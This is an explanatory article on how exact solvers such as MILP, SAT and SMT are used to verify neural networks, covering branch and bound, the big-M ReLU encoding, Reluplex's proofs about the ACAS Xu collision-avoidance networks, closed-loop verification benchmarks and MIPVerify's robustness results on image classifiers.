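# Exact Mathematical Programming Solvers in AI Safety and the Limits of Their Scale

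## What exact solvers do and what their answers guarantee

An exact solver is a program that takes a problem written in mathematics and, given enough time, either finds a correct solution (the best one, if the problem asks for the best) or proves that none exists. Engineers have long used these programs for scheduling and checking circuit designs. Over roughly the last decade, AI safety researchers have also applied them to neural networks and the software around them. Researchers use solvers to prove that no small change to an image alters a classifier's answer, or to find the smallest change that does; to work out which inputs suffice for a decision; to choose tests when they can run only a few; and to check what an AI agent may do.

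Testing a model on a million inputs shows how it behaves on those inputs but guarantees nothing about the rest. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the trouble this caused with adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies with high confidence. Researchers judged defences by attacking them, but a new class of attack often defeated defences that had survived earlier ones. An exact solver searches the whole space of permitted alterations, so if it finds no adversarial example, no attack within that space can succeed. However, solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and the networks that exact methods can handle are tiny compared with the language models now in everyday use.

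### Linear programs, MILP, SAT and SMT

A linear program has unknown numbers, constraints and an objective. Each constraint multiplies the unknowns by fixed numbers, adds the results and compares the total with a constant, as in 2x + 2y ≤ 3. The objective is another such sum, which the solver makes as large or as small as the constraints permit. Linear programs are comparatively easy to solve because there are algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

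A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. This requirement can change the optimum. If x and y are at least 0 and 2x + 2y ≤ 3, the largest possible x + y is 1.5, but it falls to 1 if both must be whole. Whole-number variables matter here mostly because a variable that can only be 0 or 1 works as a switch, which lets a linear program express "either this or that". They also make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists unless P = NP.

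In Boolean satisfiability (SAT), every variable is true or false, and the formula is usually a list of clauses, each joining a few variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause true at once. The formula is satisfiable if such an assignment exists and unsatisfiable otherwise.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) allows the pieces joined by "and", "or" and "not" to be statements about numbers. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) gives a small example with two real variables: 2.5p + 3.1q must be at least 6, p must equal 1 or 2, and if p equals 2 then q must be at most 1.1. The values p = 2 and q = 1.05 satisfy these constraints, but p = 2.3 and q = 1 do not, because p is neither 1 nor 2.

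The same authors state that a claim follows from a set of assumptions exactly when the assumptions and the claim's negation are together unsatisfiable. A solver can therefore prove that something always holds by searching for an exception and establishing that none exists. The choice between the formats is partly a matter of convenience. Rocha Filho and colleagues, for example, write their constraints as logic and then use a MILP solver.

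### Branch and bound

MILP solvers work mainly by branch and bound. The solver first drops the requirement that certain variables be whole numbers, which leaves a linear program it can solve quickly. This easier problem, called a relaxation, allows every solution to the original problem and some that violate the whole-number requirement, so no solution to the original can beat its best value. If the relaxation's best solution has whole numbers wherever the original problem requires them, it also solves the original, and the solver can stop.

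The relaxation usually gives some switch a fractional value, such as 0.75. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, one with that switch set to 0 and one with it set to 1, and solves the relaxation of each. It keeps the best true solution found so far and discards any case whose bound is no better, without searching it further. It keeps splitting the remaining cases until none are left.

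Throughout this search, the solver tracks the value of the best solution found so far and the best value still possible in the open cases. The difference between them is the optimality gap. A gap of zero proves that the solution is optimal. A user who stops the search earlier still has a feasible solution and a limit on how much better any other could be.

In the worst case, the splitting produces every combination of switches, which means 2^100 combinations for 100 switches. Solvers do much better in practice. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists the techniques that modern solvers combine: branching and bounding, constraints that cut away invalid solutions, simplification before the search starts, decomposition into smaller problems, and quick guesses at good solutions. No single technique explains the progress, but together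 with faster hardware they have made MILP solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. If a solver has to try every combination, though, a millionfold speed-up lets it handle only about 20 more switches in the same time.

### Learning from a dead end

SAT solvers also split into cases, but they have no objective and so no bound for discarding cases. They mainly use conflict-driven clause learning. Biere (2023) lists Grasp (1997) and Chaff (2001) as the seminal solvers of this kind.

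A solver of this kind guesses a value for one variable and follows the consequences. If all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the last one has to be true, and that may force further values in other clauses. When two clauses force opposite values on the same variable, the solver traces which guesses led to the conflict, adds a new clause that forbids that combination, and goes back to the earliest point where the new clause has an effect.

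*Real-time Proof Checking for Distributed Incremental SAT Solving* (Schreiber, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) uses the clauses "a or b" and "a or not b" as an illustration. Suppose a formula contains these two clauses, "not a or c", "not a or not c", and hundreds of other variables. The solver has already guessed values for fifty of those other variables when it tries a = false. The first clause then forces b to be true, and the second forces b to be false. This conflict doesn't depend on any of the fifty earlier guesses, so the solver learns the clause "a", which prevents the same conflict under every other setting of the fifty. Since a must now be true, "not a or c" and "not a or not c" force c to be both true and false. This second conflict doesn't depend on any guess, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

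The learned clauses also serve as a proof. *Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2025) defines this proof as a sequence of clauses, output by the solver, that ends with the empty clause, which offers no alternatives and so can never be true. In the example, the sequence is "a" followed by the empty clause. A separate program can check each new clause by setting everything in it to false and confirming that the earlier clauses then lead to a contradiction. The checker does no searching, so it can be short and simple, and readers can rely on it without having to trust the solver.

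SMT solvers combine this kind of search with procedures for arithmetic. The search proposes which numerical statements are true, and the arithmetic procedures check whether any numbers satisfy all of them.

### A neural network as a list of constraints

A ReLU network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, then adds up the results and a constant to get a number z. It then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which outputs z if z is positive (the neuron is "on") and 0 otherwise (it is "off"). Every operation in the network is linear except the ReLU, which bends at zero.

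Verifying a network requires a specification, which formally states which inputs are considered and what must hold of the output. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) defines a verification query as a network, a set of inputs, and a set of outputs that usually represents unsafe behaviour. The query is satisfiable if some input in the input set produces an output in the output set, so "satisfiable" normally means that the network can behave unsafely, and "unsatisfiable" means that it is proved safe for those inputs. For an image classifier, the input set might contain every image in which each pixel differs by at most 0.1 from the same pixel in a given photograph (the perturbation set), and the unsafe outputs would be those in which some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. Deciding such queries is NP-complete for ReLU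 networks.

The sums inside the network are already linear constraints. What remains is the bend, and here the switch comes in. Suppose that for every input under consideration the number z entering a neuron lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l negative and u positive. Write h for the output and a for a variable that must be 0 or 1. The "big-M" encoding replaces h = max(0, z) with four linear constraints:

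- h ≥ 0 keeps the output from going negative.
- h ≥ z keeps the output from falling below the incoming sum.
- h ≤ u·a forces the output down to 0 when a = 0. When a = 1 it only repeats that h cannot exceed u.
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a) forces the output down to z when a = 1. When a = 0 it permits anything up to z − l, which is never below 0, so it has no effect.

With a = 0, the output is 0 and the second constraint allows only sums that are zero or negative. With a = 1, the output is z and the first constraint allows only sums that are zero or positive. The name comes from the older practice of replacing both u and −l with one constant M, large enough that a constraint has no effect when it should be inactive. Tjeng and colleagues used the two separate bounds, which allow fewer solutions that the network could not produce when the solver lets a take values between 0 and 1.

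*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the encoding is exact, meaning that every true pair of z and h satisfies the constraints for some a and no other pair does. Applying the encoding to every neuron gives an exact MILP for the whole network. The theorem holds only if the bounds l and u are valid. Suppose a neuron's sum can reach 2 but a faulty program supplies u = 1. The third constraint then caps the output at 1, and the solver will wrongly certify that the output never exceeds 1.5, although some input drives it to 2.

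If a neuron's lower bound l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and h = z. If its upper bound u is at most 0, it is always off and h = 0. Only neurons whose bounds straddle zero, called unstable neurons, need a binary variable each, which is why so much later work went into tightening the bounds.

### A proof with two neurons

Here is a network small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. It has two neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and its output is y = h1 + h2. The claim is that y never exceeds 2.5.

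The crudest method propagates intervals through the network. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the claim, because the method treats the neurons as independent. They cannot both reach 2 at once, since h1 does so only when x2 = 1 and h2 only when x2 = −1. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a nearly identical network.

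A linear relaxation does better. For z between −2 and 2, the graph of the ReLU is flat from (−2, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (2, 2). The smallest convex region containing this graph is the triangle with those three corners, and the "triangle relaxation" allows any point (z, h) in it. The triangle's upper edge gives the constraint h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is h ≤ z/2 + 1 when l = −2 and u = 2.

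A MILP solver produces exactly this triangle when it drops the requirement that a be a whole number, by an argument Liao and colleagues give. If a may take any value from 0 to 1, the upper bound u·a rises with a, while the other upper bound, z − l·(1 − a), falls because l is negative. The largest permitted h is where the two bounds meet, at a = (z − l)/(u − l), and substituting that value into u·a gives the triangle's upper edge.

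Adding the two edges gives y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. The x2 terms cancel, leaving y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3. The relaxation therefore improves the bound from 4 to 3, but this still doesn't prove the claim. One input that reaches the bound is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where the relaxation sets both switches to 0.75 and both neuron outputs to 1.5. In the real network, both neurons output 1 at this input, so y = 2. The true maximum therefore lies between 2 and 3, an optimality gap of 1.

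Next the solver splits on the first neuron. If the neuron is off, h1 = 0 and y equals h2, which is at most 2. That is below 2.5, so the solver closes this case.

If the first neuron is on, h1 = x1 + x2 exactly, while h2 still has its triangle relaxation. The bound becomes x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is 3 again at x1 = x2 = 1. The first split hasn't improved the bound in this half, so the solver has to split on the second neuron as well. If the second neuron is on, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If it is off, y = x1 + x2, which is also at most 2, so no open case remains.

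This proves the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square, with three closed cases instead of the four that full enumeration of the switches would have taken. The bound is 2 in every case and the input (1, 0) attains it, so the gap is zero and the proof also establishes that the maximum is exactly 2.

How much splitting a query needs depends on how close the claimed bound is to the true one. The triangle relaxation alone would have proved "y is at most 3.5" with no splitting, and running the network on (1, 0) would have disproved "y is at most 1.5". The hard queries lie in between, where the claim is true but the relaxation is too loose to prove it. Each split makes one neuron linear, which removes that neuron's relaxation error. According to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), the scalability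 of such a verifier depends on which neuron it splits next. The order makes no difference in the two-neuron network because the network is symmetrical.

### Four things an exact answer can give

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation are sound but incomplete, because they return no answer for some properties, such as "y is at most 2.5". Branch and bound on the exact encoding is both sound and complete. A program that only searches for bad inputs can find them but can never prove that none exist.

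A complete verifier is guaranteed to answer every query only if it has enough time. Tjeng and colleagues point out that under a time limit it behaves like an incomplete verifier and leaves some queries open, though the user can answer more of them by waiting longer. Liao and colleagues ran a full MILP encoding for up to 10,000 seconds per image on a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs. It certified 40% of the images as robust, and attacks showed that about 10% were not, which left about half undecided.

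When an exact solver does finish, what its user holds depends on the question.

The proof in the two-neuron example covers every input within the specification, including inputs no one has tried and attacks not yet invented. It does not extend beyond the specification. For example, a proof about pixel changes of up to 0.1 does not cover a change of 0.11.

If the claim had been "y is at most 1.5", the solver would have returned the input (1, 0) as a counterexample, meaning a concrete input that violates the specification. A counterexample is the most reliable of the four because anyone can check it by running the network on that input, and one that passes this check is valid even if the solver has a bug.

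A proof of optimality shows that no solution is better than the one found. In the example, it is the step from "some input gives 2" to "the maximum is 2". When the goal is to minimize something, such as the change that fools a classifier, the proof shows that no smaller change works. A good heuristic may find the best solution in a second, while a solver may need a day to prove that it is the best. The scoring rules for constraint solvers in the *Proceedings of the 2026 XCSP3 Competition* (2026) reflect this difference. A solver that finds the best value without proving it optimal earns one point if no other solver proved it either, and half a point if one did.

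The fourth answer is that no solution exists. Suppose a safety team wants a set of twenty tests that covers every pair of settings and stays within a budget. If an exact solver proves that there is no such set, the team knows that its requirements conflict and that it must relax one of them. By contrast, the team learns little if a heuristic finds none, because the search may have been poor. A proof that a property holds for all inputs is logically the same result, an unsatisfiable formula, but in that case it is the answer the team hoped for.

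A solver's answer of "satisfiable" is easier to trust than an answer of "unsatisfiable". PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) reports the results of a contest for optimisation over true/false variables. The organisers use a verifier program to confirm that each reported solution meets all the constraints, and they guarantee only these answers. For an answer of "unsatisfiable", they can check only that no other solver found a solution, and they call such an answer "not reliable". Without a proof that a second program can check, trusting an "unsatisfiable" answer means trusting that the solver's code is correct.

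### How strong the solvers are in 2026

The SAT Competition is the field's main yardstick for general solvers. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* sets out the rules for 2026, among them a collection of 300 to 600 test problems and separate prizes for solvers that AI systems wrote or tuned. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology whose solver Mallob won the parallel track, gives the best results:

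| Track | Processor cores | Time limit per input | Inputs solved by the best solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best single-core solver in 2025 solved 327 of 400 problems and the best parallel solver solved 337. The problems change from year to year, so the lower counts in 2026 do not mean that solvers got worse.

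The 2026 tracks solved similar numbers of inputs, although they allowed very different amounts of computation per input: 5,000 core-seconds (cores multiplied by seconds) in the main track, 32,000 in the parallel track and 160,000 in the cloud track. With five times the computation of the parallel track, the cloud track solved only one more input, though it also returned its answers within 200 seconds. This is only one comparison, and Mallob was the only qualified entrant in the cloud track. Still, it fits the expectation that, when difficulty can grow exponentially, more hardware solves feasible problems faster but makes few others feasible.

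The tracks also have different rules on proof. In the main track, a solver must support its answer with either a satisfying assignment or a proof of unsatisfiability, and SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) lists the formally verified checkers for these proofs. The parallel track requires the assignment but not the proof, so the fastest "unsatisfiable" answers in the table may come without a certificate.

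Mallob's developers entered two versions in the SAT Competition 2026, Quick and Safe (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026, *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*). Safe checks every reasoning step while the solver runs. According to SAtRes, Safe did significantly worse than Quick overall, but the gap should not be attributed entirely to checking, because Safe also uses a different underlying solver. Direct measurements suggest that checking adds moderate overhead. Schreiber, Fleury and colleagues measured a mean overhead below 33% for real-time checking on up to 1,216 cores, in a setting where the formula grows as the user works. For ordinary one-off problems, Götz, Dörr and Schreiber (2026), in *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving*, report an overhead of roughly 21%.

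Checking on the fly leaves no proof for a third party to inspect. Götz and colleagues built a system that writes the proof to disk, also in parallel. Writing it slowed the solver by 13% to 24%. On problems that took more than a minute to solve, checking it afterwards added another 11% on average with 48 cores and 48% with 3,072. The largest proof in their experiments filled 2 tebibytes (about two thousand gigabytes), for a formula with only 273 variables that the solver had settled in a little over four minutes.

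## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs by an SMT solver

In 2017, exact verification moved from toy networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons to a real design problem in aviation. Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns of impending collisions, and a successor to it was planned. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the successor's version for unmanned aircraft. The designers had computed the best manoeuvre for each situation in advance, but the resulting table exceeded 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Neural networks trained to imitate the table needed less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which did not amount to a proof.

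The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance ρ in feet to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to it and its relative heading ψ, both in radians, and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft in feet per second. Its five outputs score the possible advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left (WL), weak right (WR), strong left (SL) and strong right (SR). The prototype selects the advisory with the lowest score.

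Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, where "clear of conflict" must not win:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⟹ y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR)

Property 8 applies when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". For an intruder behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction, the network should repeat "weak left" or give the all-clear:

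0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own, v_int ≤ 1200 ⟹ min(y_COC, y_WL) ≤ min(y_WR, y_SL, y_SR)

In each case the solver searches for an input that meets the conditions on the left and breaks the one on the right.

### How Reluplex works

An ordinary SMT solver treats every ReLU as a choice between "on" and "off", so one of these networks can have up to 2^300 combinations. Reluplex, whose name joins "ReLU" and "simplex", delays each choice as long as it can.

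The simplex method is a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. It assigns a value to every variable and keeps all the equations true, but temporarily lets some values violate their bounds. The equations express some variables, called basic, in terms of the others. When the algorithm changes a non-basic variable, it updates the basic ones to match. To change a basic variable directly, it first swaps that variable's role with a non-basic one, a step called a pivot. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no permitted change to the non-basic variables can move it closer to the bound it violates, the constraints have no solution.

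Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, the incoming sum z and the output h, and lets h = max(0, z) fail for a time as well. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two neurons, where z1 = x, z2 = −x and the output is y = h1 + h2. The query asks whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Leaving out the pivots, the search runs as follows:

1. All variables start at 0. The equations and both ReLUs hold, but y is below its lower bound of 0.5.
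2. Reluplex raises y to 0.5, and h1 follows. Now every variable is within its bounds, but the first ReLU fails, because h1 is 0.5 while z1 is 0.
3. Reluplex raises z1 to 0.5. This pulls x up to 0.5 and z2 down to −0.5. The second neuron is off and h2 is already 0, so everything holds.

The input x = 0.5 answers the query, and the solver never had to guess whether a neuron was on or off.

Some ReLUs keep failing after repair, so once Reluplex has repaired the same one five times, it splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case. It also uses the equations to tighten the variables' bounds, which can determine whether other neurons are on or off without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons determined all the rest. When the bounds contradict each other, the solver traces the cause and may undo several splits at once, much as a SAT solver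 does after a conflict.

Reluplex's developers compared it with five general solvers on eight simple queries that had solutions, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, solved three in about a second each and timed out whenever it had to split a query into cases. Gurobi's result may be partly due to the encoding, which used one very large constant M instead of tight bounds for each neuron.

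### What Reluplex proved and refuted

| Property | Networks and result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: COC score at most 1500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 4.6 days |
| 2. Same situation: COC never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not COC | 42 proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: not COC | 42 proved | 3.5 hours |
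| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: COC | 1 proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: COC or weak left | 1 refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away after strong left: COC | 1 proved | 5.5 hours |

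Of the 171 network-property pairs, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and did not resolve the other 5. The finished queries took about ten days of computing in total. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, and its safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee that the proofs are sound.

Of the two refuted properties, property 2 was wrongly specified. Its counterexamples were acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real defect, an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network.

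Proof time also depends heavily on the size of the region the proof covers. For one input point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any input alters the advisory, 221 seconds for changes of up to 0.025, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### Why verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can be fast on every such query unless P = NP. The problem is in NP because running the network is enough to check a proposed solution. To show that the problem is also NP-hard, the proof turns any 3-SAT formula (a SAT formula with three parts in each clause) into a question about a network. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is a standard NP-complete problem. The version of the proof given here is slightly simpler than the original.

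The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A plain variable x contributes x to its clause, and "not x" contributes 1 − x. Each clause with contributions q1, q2 and q3 has a neuron ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which outputs 1 if all three parts are false and 0 if at least one is true. The sum U of these outputs is the number of false clauses, so the query requires U ≤ 0.

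For example, the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)" has the neurons ReLU(1 − a − b − c) and ReLU(a + b − c − 1). Setting a and b to 1 and c to 0 makes the second neuron output 1, so this assignment fails. Setting only a to 1 makes both neurons output 0, so this assignment satisfies the formula.

So far the inputs may also take values between 0 and 1, which would invalidate the argument. If every input is 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5 and U is 0, whatever the formula. The published proof includes a condition meant to exclude such values, which requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. But every x from 0 to 1 meets that condition, including 0.5. The gap is easy to close with the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Let W be the sum of this expression over all the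 inputs. Requiring W ≤ 0 then forces every input to be exactly 0 or 1.

The resulting verification query has a solution exactly when the 3-SAT formula does. Encoding a formula with v variables and c clauses takes only c + 2v neurons in a single hidden layer, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The annual competition for network verifiers uses this construction as a test. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark called SAT ReLU, with 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas of 2 to 100 variables. Its networks also have v inputs and c + 2v hidden neurons. The organisers know the right verdicts in advance, which nobody does for most networks, so a wrong answer exposes a bug in the verifier.

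### Few inputs, many layers

The reduction needs one input per variable, and ACAS Xu has only five inputs. With so few inputs, verifying a network with a single hidden layer would be feasible. Each neuron switches on or off across a flat boundary in the input space, and n such boundaries cut a d-dimensional space into at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With five inputs and 50 neurons, the size of one ACAS Xu layer, this gives about 2.4 million regions, compared with 2^50 (about 10^15) on-off patterns. The network is linear within each region, so solving one small linear program per region settles the query. For a fixed number of inputs, the work grows only polynomially with n.

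Verification becomes hard again when networks are deep. The two-neuron network 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches each half over the whole interval. A stack of k such networks has one input and 2k neurons, but its output zigzags through 2^k straight pieces. Repeated folding can also extract a full set of true/false values from the binary digits of a single number, so verifying deep networks is NP-hard even with one input. Like the 3-SAT proof, this rules out a fast general method only if P ≠ NP, which was still an open conjecture in late 2026.

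Because there are few inputs, modern tools can split the box of permitted inputs into smaller boxes instead of guessing the states of neurons, then propagate bounds through the network for each box. As a box shrinks, more neurons become stable and the bounds get tighter. The method is still complete for ReLU networks. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) applies it to property 6, on the same network that took Reluplex 50 hours. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, and the example's settings let it process up to 1,000 boxes at a time.

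The competition's version of ACAS Xu checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. In 2025 each tool had 116 seconds per query, about 1/1,500 of the time Reluplex spent on property 6, though on newer hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, all of which entered the ACAS Xu benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a program that makes such problems harder by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. Its developers, who start from ACAS Xu and other benchmarks, argue that many older test problems can't distinguish between modern verifiers because they are too easy or too hard.

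### From one decision to a whole encounter

A proof of property 3 covers a single moment of a head-on approach, so it doesn't establish that the two aircraft will miss each other. The networks run in a closed loop, where each advisory changes the aircraft's state, the new state changes the next inputs, and another of the 45 networks may take over. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advisories avoids collisions.

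Tools for verifying closed-loop systems usually compute, for each time step, a set containing every state the system could have reached. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe. But each set is somewhat too large, and the excess carries over into the next step. After many steps, the sets may include collisions that could never happen, which makes the result inconclusive.

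ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, tests such tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on twelve benchmarks. One benchmark is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that gives pilots instructions to climb or descend. It uses nine networks, each with three inputs and five layers of 20 neurons. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending, and it must stay more than 100 feet away vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps.

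The specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, often one of three values at each step. The tools checked a simpler version in which the pilot follows a fixed rule. When the pilot always picks the middle value, they proved safety for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and refuted it for 25.5 and 28.5. When the pilot always picks the value that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder, only 19.5 was safe. Every run took less than half a second.

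The refutations also apply to the full specification, since a pilot could make exactly those choices. The proofs don't automatically extend to it, because the choice that looks worst in one second may trigger a helpful advisory in the next, and some other sequence of choices could be more dangerous. The case of 19.5 feet per second therefore remains unresolved for a pilot who chooses freely.

The other benchmarks replace the aircraft with cars, pendulums, robots and spacecraft. These are some of the results for three of the tools:

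| System | State dimensions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | undecided | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | undecided |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
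| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |
| Airplane | 12 | refuted, 6.8 s | refuted, 6.1 s | refuted, 1.9 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | no result | undecided |

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results are for slightly different systems. It found a violation on a single pendulum, while the other three tools proved the standard version safe.

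Difficulty depends on more than the number of state dimensions. Two tools proved the 12-dimensional quadrotor safe, but none proved or disproved the safety of the four-dimensional docking problem, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear safety condition. Training also matters, since CORA verified the robustly trained navigation controller about 180 times faster than the standard one. All the controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

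Researchers have recently applied branch and bound to these loops as well. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) lay out all the time steps as one computation, with a copy of the controller and the dynamics for each step. Their program, CLIPPER, can then split on a neuron or on the state at any step, and it tracks how later states depend on earlier ones. They tested it on discrete-time versions of twelve ARCH-COMP problems. Eight of the twelve specifications hold, and CLIPPER certified six of those eight, for systems with four to six state dimensions.

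CLIPPER was much faster than two earlier tools that encode the whole loop as a MILP. For a wheeled robot with four state dimensions and 50 time steps, it took 79 seconds, while the MILP tools took about 1.1 and 4.5 hours. The MILP tools could handle only four of the twelve problems, mostly because their encodings require ReLU controllers. CORA, which uses no MILP, solved the robot problem in 13 seconds.

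No tool in this comparison certified the docking problem or the quadrotor. CORA had proved the quadrotor safe in continuous time at ARCH-COMP, but it could not settle the discrete-time version. A successful proof may therefore depend on which model of the dynamics the researchers chose.

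## Image classifiers: how relaxation replaced exact encoding

Verifiers can cut the input region of ACAS Xu into small boxes because it has only five inputs. An image classifier has at least one input per pixel, and halving every pixel's range once in a 28-by-28 image would produce 2^784 boxes. For images, verifiers therefore split on neurons, and the amount of computation depends mainly on how many neurons are unstable.

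### The MILP approach

MIPVerify, a program Tjeng and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds the big-M encoding of a classifier and passes it to a MILP solver. They tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The solver checked whether changing each pixel of an image by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, could make the network mislabel it. It had 1,200 seconds per image on eight processor cores.

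| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | ε | Images settled | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional | certified (linear) | 4,804 | 121 | 0.1 | 100% | 3.5 s |
| Digits, large convolutional | certified (linear) | 48,064 | 312 | 0.1 | 99.99% | 46 s |
| Digits, small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 0.1 | 97.0% | 136 s |
| Digits, two hidden layers | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 0.1 | 100% | 3.7 s |
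| Digits, one hidden layer | certified (semidefinite) | 500 | 298 | 0.1 | 83.6% | 312 s |
| Photographs, small convolutional | certified (linear) | 6,244 | 371 | 2/255 | 99.6% | 22 s |
| Photographs, residual | certified (linear) | 107,496 | 1,906 | 8/255 | 99.7% | 15 s |

An image counts as settled if the solver finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. Adversarial training trains the network on images that an attack has altered. Certified training uses a linear or semidefinite relaxation to compute an upper bound on the worst-case error, then minimises that bound.

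For the first network, MIPVerify showed that exactly 4.38% of the test images have an adversarial example within 0.1, the first exact figure of this kind for an MNIST classifier. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, had found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the images. The best earlier proof method could show only that the figure was at most 5.82%.

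The residual network has more than 100,000 ReLUs, several orders of magnitude more than any complete verifier had handled before. But it mislabels 73% of the unaltered photographs, and those need no proof of robustness.

The total number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty. The first and third networks have the same architecture, but the third took almost forty times as long because training left it with more than four times as many unstable neurons.

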